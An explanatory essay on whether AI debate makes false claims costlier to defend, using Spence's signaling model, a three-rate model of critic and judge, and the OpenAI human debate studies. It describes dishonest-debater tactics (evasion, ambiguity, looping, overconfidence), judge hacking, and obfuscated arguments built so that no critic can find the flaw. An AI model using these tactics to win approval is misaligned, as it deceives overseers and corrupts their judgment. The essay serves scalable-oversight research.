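# Whether AI debate restores single crossing by making false claims costlier to defend

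## Single crossing and why approval-based evaluation may lack it

In economics, a signal is a costly, visible action that conveys something other people cannot observe directly. A degree may signal ability to an employer, and a long warranty may signal quality to a buyer. Such a signal carries information only if, at every level of the signal, one more unit costs the worse type (the weaker worker or the maker of the shoddier product) more than it costs the better type. Economists call this condition single crossing.

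Single crossing matters for AI because developers train and test many AI systems by asking an evaluator, human or machine, which answers look good. The evaluator has to guess whether an answer is true from how convincing it is. If a capable system can make a false answer convincing as easily as a true one, approval no longer distinguishes the two. AI safety via debate is a proposal that might restore the difference by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Each system is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case.

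### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modelled an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants will be when hiring them. In his numerical example, a Group I member produces 1 for the employer and a Group II member produces 2. Applicants can acquire schooling before they apply, which has no effect on their productivity. Acquiring y units takes money and effort, with a total cost of y for a Group I member and y/2 for a Group II member.

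Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of schooling belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I. He then offers a wage of 2 at or above y* and 1 below it. Nobody gains by stopping partway or going past y*, so each applicant chooses between no schooling with a wage of 1 and y* units with a wage of 2. Group I chooses no schooling if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1. Group II chooses y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. At y* = 1.5, for example, a Group I member who got the schooling would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a Group II member ends up with 1.25 instead of 1.

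This is a separating outcome, in which the types send different signals and the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome, they send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Separation can leave both groups worse off than if nobody signaled. If the groups are equally large and nobody signals, everyone earns the average product, 1.5. Under separation, Group I earns 1, and Group II keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its schooling.

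Let C(a, θ) be the cost to type θ of sending signal a, where a higher θ is a better type. Single crossing holds when ∂²C/∂a∂θ < 0, meaning that the marginal cost of the signal falls as the type improves. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) assumes this form of the condition. In Spence's example, the marginal cost is 1 for the worse type and ½ for the better type. The name comes from a graph with the signal on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical, where each type's curves connect the combinations it finds equally good. The worse type's curves are steeper everywhere, so a curve of one type can cross a curve of the other only once. Because the condition concerns marginal cost, a type can have a lower total cost than another and still fail to stand out by raising its signal further, if its marginal cost is higher.

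Now suppose schooling costs both groups the same amount, y. Under the old wage schedule, everybody gets the schooling if y* is below 1 and nobody does if y* is above 1. (At exactly 1 everyone is indifferent, so any sorting would be a coincidence.) If everybody gets it, the employer soon discovers that his educated hires come from both groups and lowers their wage to the average, which is 1.5 if the groups are the same size. All applicants still get the schooling as long as 1.5 − y* exceeds the wage of 1 they would earn without it. A requirement of y* = 0.4, for example, can therefore persist indefinitely, even though the employer learns nothing from it about which group an applicant belongs to.

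As the cost difference in Spence's model shrinks, signaling becomes wasteful well before the difference reaches zero. If a unit of schooling costs Group I an amount a₁ and Group II a smaller amount a₂, the thresholds that separate them run from 1/a₁ to 1/a₂. With costs of 1 and 0.9, the threshold must lie between 1 and 1.11, and Group II spends at least 90% of its wage gain on schooling. Frankel and Kartik find the same pattern with a continuum of types. For a standard family of cost and benefit functions, the share of the sender's gain lost to signaling is β/(β + σ), where β is how steeply rewards rise with perceived type and σ is how quickly the cost advantage of better types grows. When both equal 1, half the gain is lost, and if σ falls to 0.25, the loss rises to 80%.

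The formula also implies that when costs split into a difficulty common to all types and a strain that varies by type, raising the common difficulty does not change the wasted share. For example, a harder exam does not help good candidates if it is harder for everyone in the same proportion.

Single crossing makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Separation also depends on how finely the signal can vary and what the receiver expects. Spence points out that his two groups would not separate if schooling came only in amounts of one or three units, because one unit would not distinguish Group II from Group I and three would cost Group II more than the extra wage. The employer's beliefs can also prevent separation. If the groups are the same size and the employer pays the average wage to anyone whose schooling falls below a threshold higher than one unit, both groups rationally buy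 no schooling.

### Approval as the wage

We can apply the model to an AI system that answers questions by treating the truth or falsity of an answer as the type and how convincing it is as the signal. The receiver is an evaluator, whose approval serves as the wage. In training from human feedback, this approval acts directly as a reward, since a higher rating strengthens whatever behaviour produced the answer. The type describes the answer rather than the system's character, because the same system may answer one question truthfully and the next falsely.

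Single crossing would then require that each further step in convincingness cost more for a false answer than for a true one. This often holds among people, because a liar has to keep a story consistent, may have to forge evidence, and risks disgrace. An AI system, however, uses about the same computation to write three confident paragraphs whether their conclusion is true or false. The remaining cost of a false answer is the approval the system loses if the evaluator notices the error. That loss may be large where the evaluator can run the code or add up the column, and false answers then cost more to make convincing. But *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes answers whose flaws are too subtle for a human to detect, and for those the expected loss falls towards zero. The marginal costs converge, and the model predicts pooling. If 70 answers in 100 are true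 and all 100 are equally convincing, the evaluator should be only 70% confident in any one of them.

An evaluator may do worse than Spence's employer, who eventually sees what his hires can do and corrects his beliefs, so he ends up paying the average wage instead of the full one. Someone who rates answers to questions too hard to check gets no such correction. He can keep fully approving a mixture of true and false answers, and training on his ratings can shift the mixture towards whatever he finds easiest to believe.

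A true answer can even take more work to convince people of than a false one, when the truth is surprising and the falsehood is familiar. Irving and his co-authors worry about this kind of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Requiring every answer to be longer or more polished doesn't obviously help. If the requirement is equally burdensome for true and false answers, it resembles the harder exam in Frankel and Kartik's model.

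This worry is derived from a model, and how close the two costs are in practice will vary with the subject and with the evaluator's means of checking. An early proposal to use costly signals in AI alignment concerned a different type, namely how well a system's goals match those of its designers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggested that a system's willingness to ask for human input might signal this match, since being overruled costs a misaligned system more. The paper also noted that a system could ask often about decisions where it loses little and stay silent about those where it would lose a lot, so counting requests would not be enough. Here too, the signal has to be costly for the bad type in particular.

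### What AI assistance has done to other signals

Labour markets offer a case of a technology that makes imitation easier. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a large online freelance platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely. After its introduction, the correlation between a letter's fit and a callback fell by 52%, with a larger fall among experienced employers, and employers put more weight on work histories, which the tool could not write. The study measures employers' responses rather than the effort of writing letters, so it does not test single crossing directly. But receivers would behave this way if a signal had become easy for everyone to produce.

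Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows how such a tool can produce pooling even though the weaker applicant still pays more in total. In one of his examples, simplified here so that the letter is the only signal, each unit of quality costs the weaker applicant 10 and the stronger one 8 without AI. The tool has a membership fee of about 0.35, after which a unit costs almost nothing, up to a limit of 0.5 units. Because writing by hand is harder for the weaker applicant, the fee becomes worth paying for him at a lower quality, 0.035. At that point the stronger applicant has a cost advantage of 0.07. Just above it, the advantage shrinks because the weaker applicant can improve his letter at almost no further cost, while each unit still costs the stronger one 8. The advantage does not return to 0.07 until quality reaches about 0.53, and getting there would cost the stronger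 applicant a further 0.33. He would gain only 0.2 from being recognized as strong, since 80% of applicants in the example are strong and the average assessment is already high. This is less than the added cost, so he stays at 0.035 and both applicants send the same letter.

Marginal costs are in the wrong order only from 0.035 to about 0.044, where the stronger applicant also starts using the tool. After that the order is right again, but with both using the tool, his marginal cost advantage is less than 0.01 per unit of quality, compared with 2 when both write by hand. He regains most of the lost advantage only beyond the tool's limit, where each further unit again costs him 8, too much for what recognition would bring him. Vaccari also gives employers a remedy, a supervised work trial in which AI cannot easily stand in for the applicant. If the employer can demand enough of this harder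 evidence, separation returns.

Cheap imitation does not always lead to pooling, however. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who buy AI output by the unit and submit it as their own, and finds that there is always an equilibrium in which signals reveal every worker's ability. More able workers still produce more from the same effort. They must post a higher signal to stay ahead of those who buy theirs, so unless AI output is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before. The result differs from Vaccari's partly because of pricing. His pooling requires a membership fee, which draws in weaker applicants first, whereas the workers in this model all face the same price per unit. As that price falls towards zero, the gain from separating disappears, and apart from a common starting wage, every worker ends up with what the least able gets.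 This matters for AI evaluation because a system that writes convincing text at negligible cost is close to that limit.

### Debate, consultancy and trained checkers

Debate, as Irving and colleagues set it up, tries to add evidence that is hard to produce for a false answer. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge follows this single line of attack and reply down to a statement he can assess, without surveying every consideration about either place. In the original design, both debaters may choose the same answer,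 and neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assign the truth to one side, called the "honest debater", and a falsehood to the other, the "dishonest debater".

The judge is a human or a weaker model, and debate is of interest only for questions the judge could not settle alone. AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and his co-authors proposed simulating stronger debaters by giving them information that the judge lacks. They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and decide most debates. With either kind of judge, the penalty for defending a false claim depends on the judge's errors, because a debater loses nothing if the judge accepts the claim even after hearing the rebuttal.

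The natural comparison for debate is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be true or false and no opponent replies. The judge can question the consultant but must come up with the questions unaided. In signaling terms, this is close to ordinary approval-based evaluation. If judges reach the truth as often after a consultancy as after a debate, then the opponent has not made false claims any harder to defend.

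Prover-verifier games train the receiver instead of adding a rival speaker. A prover writes solutions, some correct and some deliberately misleading, and a weaker verifier learns from examples to tell the two apart. The hope is that, as the verifier improves, misleading solutions become harder to pass off as correct.

Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They note that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and their proof about idealized debaters does not settle it for human judges. In a small test, they used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, took turns choosing which pixels to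 reveal, the true digit won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. The figure dropped to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.

That drop matters because commitment makes lying harder without making it harder to tell the truth. The game also forbade false statements about pixels. This is a major restriction, because debaters who argue in ordinary language can misdescribe the evidence, and the judge may be unable to check it.

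The central claim also differs slightly from single crossing. It compares how hard it is to defend a lie with how hard it is to refute one, whereas single crossing compares how hard it is to defend a false answer with how hard it is to defend a true one. True answers face an opponent too. If that opponent could invent an objection that the judge found as damaging as a real one, true answers would be as easy to defeat as lies, even if lies were easy to refute, as the claim requires.

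## How debate could make a false claim costlier to defend

Debate helps only if the opponent's attacks damage false answers more than true ones. Let an answer's survival rate be the probability that the judge still accepts it after hearing the attack. Debate restores single crossing if, at every survival rate, gaining one more point takes more effort for a false answer than for a true one. This must hold on questions where the two would take about the same effort if nobody replied. Otherwise, we would credit debate with a difference that was already there, as when the judge can run the code.

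### Composing, defending and losing

A debater has to compose an argument for its answer, defend the argument under attack, and give up some reward if the critic refutes it. If the answer is false, composing and defending the argument could take more effort, and the expected loss of reward could be larger.

The cost of composing an answer is mostly computation. If the developer has the system write many answers and submits the most persuasive one, the cost includes generating all of them. If the developer trains the system to persuade, it also includes the training. Adding an opponent doesn't directly change any of these costs.

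A lie may start to take more work than the truth when it has to be defended. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says that it is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would reach the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs a story that fits everything said so far and everything Alice might point to next, while Alice can read her next answer off the photograph. An AI system in Bob's position would have to generate and discard more candidate replies before finding one that fits. Irving and his co-authors played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left the formal experiment for later.

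The expected loss is the probability of a refutation times the reward lost if it happens. The penalty for losing a debate is that training moves the system away from whatever it did to lose.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists similar costs for people: the penalty if an audit exposes the lie, the work of falsifying the numbers, and a plain aversion to lying. Debate does not depend on the aversion, so if it works, it should work even on a system that has none.

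### A model with three rates

A debater's expected loss depends on both the critic and the judge. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the two combine.

A debater makes a claim and a critic attacks it. If the claim is false, the critic finds a real flaw with probability f, the find rate, and the judge accepts that refutation with probability u, the uphold rate. A critic who finds no real flaw invents an objection, which the judge accepts with probability s, the false-alarm rate. If the claim is true, the critic always has to invent an objection, so the claim survives with probability 1 − s. A false claim survives with probability 1 − fu − (1 − f)s. The difference is f(u − s).

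Because the gap is a product, it is zero if either the critic or the judge is useless. For example, if the judge accepts invented objections as often as real ones, there is no gap even when the critic finds every flaw.

Now let a win pay +1, a loss −1 and making no claim 0. Claiming then pays if the survival rate is above 0.5.

| Case | f | u | s | True claim survives | False claim survives | Which claims pay |
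|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able critic, able judge | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | Only true ones |
| Critic rarely finds the flaw | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Both |
| Judge is easily misled | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 | Neither |

With an able critic and judge, a true claim earns 0.8 on average and a false one loses 0.16, so the types separate, and a debater who may stay silent speaks only when its claim is true. If the same judge works with a critic who rarely finds the flaw, a false claim earns 0.72, and debaters make both true and false claims. This can happen even with a strong critic if neither side can find the flaw in the argument. For this judge, the critic has to find more than half of all flaws before false claims lose on average.

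When the judge is easily misled, every claim loses on average, even a true one, so a debater does best to say nothing whether or not it is right. This is also pooling, but this time debaters who are right and debaters who are wrong both stay silent.

A harsher penalty can, in theory, make up for a weak critic. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models senders with no interest in truthfulness and receivers who punish anyone who has deceived them. Deception persists unless the punishment is harsh enough to make signals reliable. With the weak critic, suppose the penalty for losing is 7 instead of 1. A claim then has a positive expected payoff only if its survival rate is above 0.875, so true claims gain 0.2 on average and false ones lose 0.12. But if the false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.13, true claims lose as well. A designer who relies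 on the penalty therefore has to know the survival rates to within one or two percentage points, on questions whose answers the designer does not know.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a milder version. A debater gets +1 for convincingly refuting the previous statement, 0 for conceding, and −2 when the other side refutes their statement. If the penalty were only 1, a debater who had just lost a point would always try to win it back with a bad argument, since the debate might end before anyone replied. By the essay's own rough estimate, these payoffs lead to honesty if even the easiest lie is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. The essay adds that if every argument, good or bad, had some objection that convinced the judge at first, honesty would still be an equilibrium, because an honest opponent would concede. Against other opponents, though, an honest argument would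 be no safer than a dishonest one. The author later acknowledged that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to zero-sum scoring.

A real debate may not allow silence. In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters have to state an answer. They suggest that judges should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can show that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise every debate could end with a claim that nobody can know the answer. A debater who must answer but may choose its answer will compare the two survival rates with each other instead of with 0.5. Even with the weak critic, choosing the truth then adds 0.08 to its expected reward, which is reason enough to choose it if the effort of finding the true answer subtracts less than that. When the experimenter assigns the sides, as in most tests, the debater has no choice for the critic to influence,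 and the gap between the survival rates shows up only in the verdicts.

### How honest claims can stay cheap

With the able critic and judge, an honest debater's expected penalty is very small, because it loses only when the judge accepts an invented objection. This may seem odd given Spence's model, in which better workers have to buy schooling to stand out.

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honest signals need not be costly, even between animals with conflicting interests. In its simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but signaling a higher one kills it, so every animal signals its true quality. The signals stay honest because the cost rises steeply when an animal exaggerates. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and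 colleagues, 2023) generalized the result, showing that the cost of an honest signal at equilibrium has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be negative, meaning that the signal benefits the sender regardless of how anyone responds.

Lachmann and his co-authors compare the peacock with the sparrow. A peacock's tail takes a lot of effort to grow and carry around. A male sparrow's black bib, which advertises fighting ability, takes almost none to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. The signals differ because a sparrow that doubts a bib can test it by starting a fight, while a peahen cannot verify a male's genetic quality before she chooses. They predict that animals will use low-effort signals when their interests coincide or when the receiver can verify the message, and burdensome ones otherwise. AI-written text takes little effort to produce, so its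 honesty would have to be enforced the way the bib's is, by challenging doubtful claims, and debate is one way to do that.

Biologists can observe this kind of punishment directly. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment in which researchers altered a facial stripe on a cooperative fish species. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much.

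Punishment also suits language because the cost of producing a sentence can't be tied to its meaning. Lachmann and his co-authors imagine a man who asks a kinsman for food using two words, one for the food and one for the number. The word "two" would have to be costly to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, but then asking for two apples would be too costly as well. Listeners can instead attach the cost to the whole sentence by punishing false requests. For the same reason, charging an AI system for each word it writes would not make its false statements more costly than its true ones.

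The drawback is that receivers sometimes punish honest signalers by mistake. The more often sparrows misread each other's bibs, the more fights honest birds get into. The debate model represents these mistakes with a false-alarm rate, and an honest debater is penalized only when a false alarm occurs.

The biologists leave open why anyone would take the trouble to punish. In debate, the critic does it because refuting a claim wins the debate. The biologists also argue that punishment should last longer than production costs, because senders profit from finding cheaper ways to make a signal but cannot lower a penalty that someone else imposes. That argument is weaker for AI systems in training, because a debater rewarded for winning is also rewarded for finding whatever sways the judge, including the judge's systematic errors. Winning through those errors, called judge hacking, lowers u or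 raises s without making any claim truer.

Finite penalties may also leave some claims indistinguishable. Kartik models a sender whose type lies between 0 and 1 and who wants to seem higher than he is. Bigger lies cost him more, and the marginal cost of a higher claim falls as his true type rises, which is the direction single crossing requires. Full separation still fails, however high the cost of lying. Almost everyone exaggerates and the receiver discounts what she hears, so a sender who told the literal truth would seem worse than he is. Because the scale stops at 1, the highest types run out of room to exaggerate and send the same top messages. Raising the cost of lying brings the outcome closer to the truth, while a cost near zero leaves a lot of pooling. The result concerns graded claims more than yes-or-no answers. By analogy, a debater asked how confident it is might overstate its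 confidence even in a debate that handles plain falsehoods well.

### Hard evidence, and sorting claims instead of speakers

Sometimes a sender cannot lie and can only choose what to withhold. Kartik traces the study of this case to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose sellers can show or hide a quality certificate but cannot forge one. The seller with the best product shows his. Buyers then infer that any seller who hides his certificate has a worse product, so the next-best seller has reason to show his too, and so on until every seller's quality is known.

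Debaters can use hard evidence of this kind, such as a pixel or a passage from a document that the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues treat it as essential, pointing out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever reveals the coin. But a small amount of evidence can be enough to check many claims. In the photograph game, each debater may reveal only one pixel, but Alice can describe any pixel in words. If she lies about one, Bob reveals it and wins, so leaving it hidden effectively concedes that she told the truth. Like the sparrow's fight, the evidence can deter lies even when no one uses it.

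Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the idea of hard evidence to AI systems themselves. A system can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but it cannot pass one beyond its ability. More capable systems can therefore imitate less capable ones, but not vice versa. In their example, a developer tests a system before deciding what it may do. If more capable systems are also better aligned, she can do as well as if she knew each system's capability and alignment. If they are worse aligned, she cannot make use of the test results and does best to give every system the same permissions.

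Such tests measure a speaker's ability but not the truth of its claims, because a system that can defend the right answer to a hard question can probably also make a good case for a wrong one. Debate sorts claims rather than speakers. One model can play both sides, so the verdict applies to the answer and doesn't establish whether the system that gave it is trustworthy. An employer in Spence's model learns something lasting about a worker, but a debate judge has to start again with each question.

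Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose reading requests for human input as a sign of alignment, which sorts speakers by their goals. The proposal relies on a difference in cost between good and bad types that exists even if nobody can check what the system says. To catch a system that asks only where it has little to lose, they suggest looking at which decisions it asks about as well as how often it asks. But the designer then needs some idea of where a misaligned system would have the most to lose.

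### From a gap to single crossing

A gap in survival rates is a weaker condition than single crossing. The gap f(u − s) compares true and false claims at one level of effort, while single crossing compares the cost of the next point at every level.

Suppose a debater can lower s by putting effort into answering invented objections, and that a given cut in s takes the same effort for either side. Cutting s by one point raises a true claim's survival rate by one point, but a false claim's by only 1 − f, because answering invented objections doesn't help when the critic has found the real flaw. The false side therefore needs 1/(1 − f) times as much effort for each further point of survival, or 2.5 times as much at a find rate of 0.6. At that find rate, and with u at 0.9, a false claim survives only 46% of the time even if s is zero. Single crossing holds comfortably under these assumptions.

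But the false side can also spend effort on hiding the flaw. If it lowers the find rate from 0.6 to 0.05, its survival rate rises from 0.42 to 0.86 and its expected reward rises by 0.88. A debater under enough pressure to win will hide the flaw whenever doing so costs less than that increase in reward. Each further point then costs the false side only about 1.05 times what it costs the true side. Spence's workers are in the same position when their costs are almost equal, and separating them uses up most of what they gain. An experiment that measured only the first debates would find a gap of 48 points and would not show that it could shrink to 4.

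Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the critic finds the flaw 60% of the time for nine falsehoods in ten and 5% of the time for the tenth. The average falsehood survives 46% of the time, which is too little to be worth defending, but the tenth survives 86% of the time. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only a digit's bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been white.

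Definitions of success in debate theory differ in how many such lies they allow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering system is right on almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which honesty must be each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does.

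### The skill-slope test

Experimenters usually measure how often the judge is right, and rarely measure the cost to each side of raising its claim's chance of survival by one percentage point. In the model, if half the claims are true, the judge's accuracy is ½ + ½f(u − s), or 50% plus half the gap between the survival rates of true and false claims. Accuracy is 74% with the able critic and judge, 52% with the weak critic, and 51.5% with the easily misled judge.

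Experiments can test whether debate makes false claims harder to defend by giving both debaters the same amount of extra skill, through more samples, more training or a better model, and measuring whether the judge's accuracy rises. The defender can use the extra skill to answer objections or hide flaws, and the critic can use it to find flaws or invent better objections. If accuracy rises, the skill has helped true claims more than false ones, as one would expect if the false side needs more skill than the true side for each further gain in its chance of surviving the debate. If accuracy stays flat, the skill has helped both sides equally, and if accuracy falls, it has helped false claims more.

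Irving and colleagues proposed a different criterion, that honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater wins against any liar. Their criterion describes the outcome at only one level of skill. An honest debater might win 80% of the time today and 60% after both sides improve. That would meet their criterion but not this one.

The slope is still only a proxy for the effort of defending a claim, because judge accuracy doesn't measure that effort. A direct measurement would fix a survival rate, say 70%, count the samples or training steps each side needs to reach it, then repeat this at 80% and 90%. Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the opponent, such as clearer writing, so the slope is evidence for debate only if it is steeper than the same judges' slope with a consultant of equal skill. A flat slope is only weak evidence against debate if the judge was already right 95%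 of the time.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that measuring the cost of honest signals reveals very little, because honesty is compatible with many different costs, including zero. They recommend altering the signals and watching what happens to the senders. Assigning a debater the false side has the advantage of allowing this kind of test, much as darkening a fish's stripe does.

Even a steep upward slope may not continue beyond the range of skill the experimenters tested. Extra skill helps the critic search for flaws, but it also helps the defender construct arguments whose flaws are hard to find. If the second effect grows faster, the find rate will fall as both debaters improve, and the judge's accuracy will fall with it.

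## Obfuscated arguments: false claims whose flaw neither side can find

A perfect critic's find rate would stay at 1 however well the other side argued. Irving and colleagues assumed perfect critics in 2018 when they proved that debate lets a weak judge settle far harder questions than it could answer alone. By the end of 2020, researchers who had spent more than a year studying debates between people had concluded that real critics could fall far short of this, because a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was flawed without either being able to find the flaw.

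### What perfect debaters can settle

For the proof, Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time computer program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Given a proof, such a program can settle any question in the class NP, where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. Whether a very large sudoku has a solution is in NP, for example, because a completed grid is easy to check.

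If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Counting primes is another example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part with the error, and after 100 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality, but Alice loses if her original total was wrong.

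This works only if Bob knows in every round where the error is. The proof ensures this by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can count the primes himself. Irving and his co-authors called the result an analogy and did not expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE.

The proof also needs the debaters to describe each stage of a computation to the judge in full. If a stage is too large to write down, a dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and decide what the description meant after the critic has chosen a target. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no access to the debate after that point, so it cannot tailor its answers to what happened next. If the debater meant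 something definite, the critic learns what it was and where to attack. If not, the copy's answers will contradict each other, which the critic can show the judge.

With cross-examination, perfect debaters can settle any question in NEXP. In this class, every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check, but the length of the proof and the time needed to check it may grow exponentially with the length of the question. Even a question of modest length could have a proof too long for anyone to write out.

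The NEXP result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. That assumption matters because, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out, finding the false subclaim in an argument may take far more computation than making the argument up. Single crossing requires that finding the flaw take less computation than making up the argument.

### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

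Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied debate by having people play the AI systems. The debaters were team members and contractors who knew some physics. The judges knew less, and the team recruited some of them through websites that pay people for small online tasks. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought and little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

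One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In their early debates, the two sides exchanged short free-form messages. This did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The researchers looked for the tactics that let the wrong side win, then changed the rules to stop those tactics.

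| Tactic | What the dishonest debater does | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ignores questions and steers away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims, and each new round is about one disputed claim |
| Ambiguity | Decides what a statement meant after the attack comes | Cross-examination |
| Misleading framing | Makes true claims that do not support the answer | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
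| Looping | Returns to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a few points |
| Overconfidence | Claims 99.99% certainty where 98% is right | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The argument used "the iceberg" ambiguously. It could mean the ice and the air together, which displace the same amount of water as before, or the ice alone, which displaces more. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made it true. Cross-examination prevents this by questioning a copy of the dishonest debater from earlier in the debate, which has to choose a meaning before knowing which step will be attacked. People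 cannot be copied, so the researchers proposed that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.

Debaters lose points for choosing the next topic, and this charge works like a signal in Spence's sense. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to pursue it, then earn them back by exposing it. A dishonest debater who searches an honest argument finds no mistake and never recovers the points. The same charge therefore leaves the honest debater with a smaller net loss, but only if they know where to look.

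Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault. If she had explained the perpetual motion machine to the judge, the judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

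None of the rule changes solved this problem.

### How to build an argument that nobody can refute

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which steps to reject. Only a few of the steps are wrong, and there are too many to search.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, without revealing those numbers. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does and offers the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that there is no such prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none.

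The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false. But a debater who could always tell which one to attack could also factor RSA-2048, by repeatedly narrowing the range until only the factor was left. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor it, so the honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest argument's proof of the test's reliability contains a mistake somewhere.

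The smaller factor lies in a range of roughly 10³⁰⁸ numbers. If the debaters divide that range into four parts, choose one, and repeat, they need about 512 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can check by division. A critic who guessed which part contained the factor in every round would find it about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

A debater can do the same thing without special number theory. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.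 The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement for each. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be false. With more rounds, the debater can make the chance that any particular step is wrong as small as they like.

In a physics debate, a debater defending a wrong answer looks for supporting claims that sound like something an honest debater would say. Each claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After choosing many such claims, the debater has usually collected several substantial false assumptions, which make the wrong answer easy to defend. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

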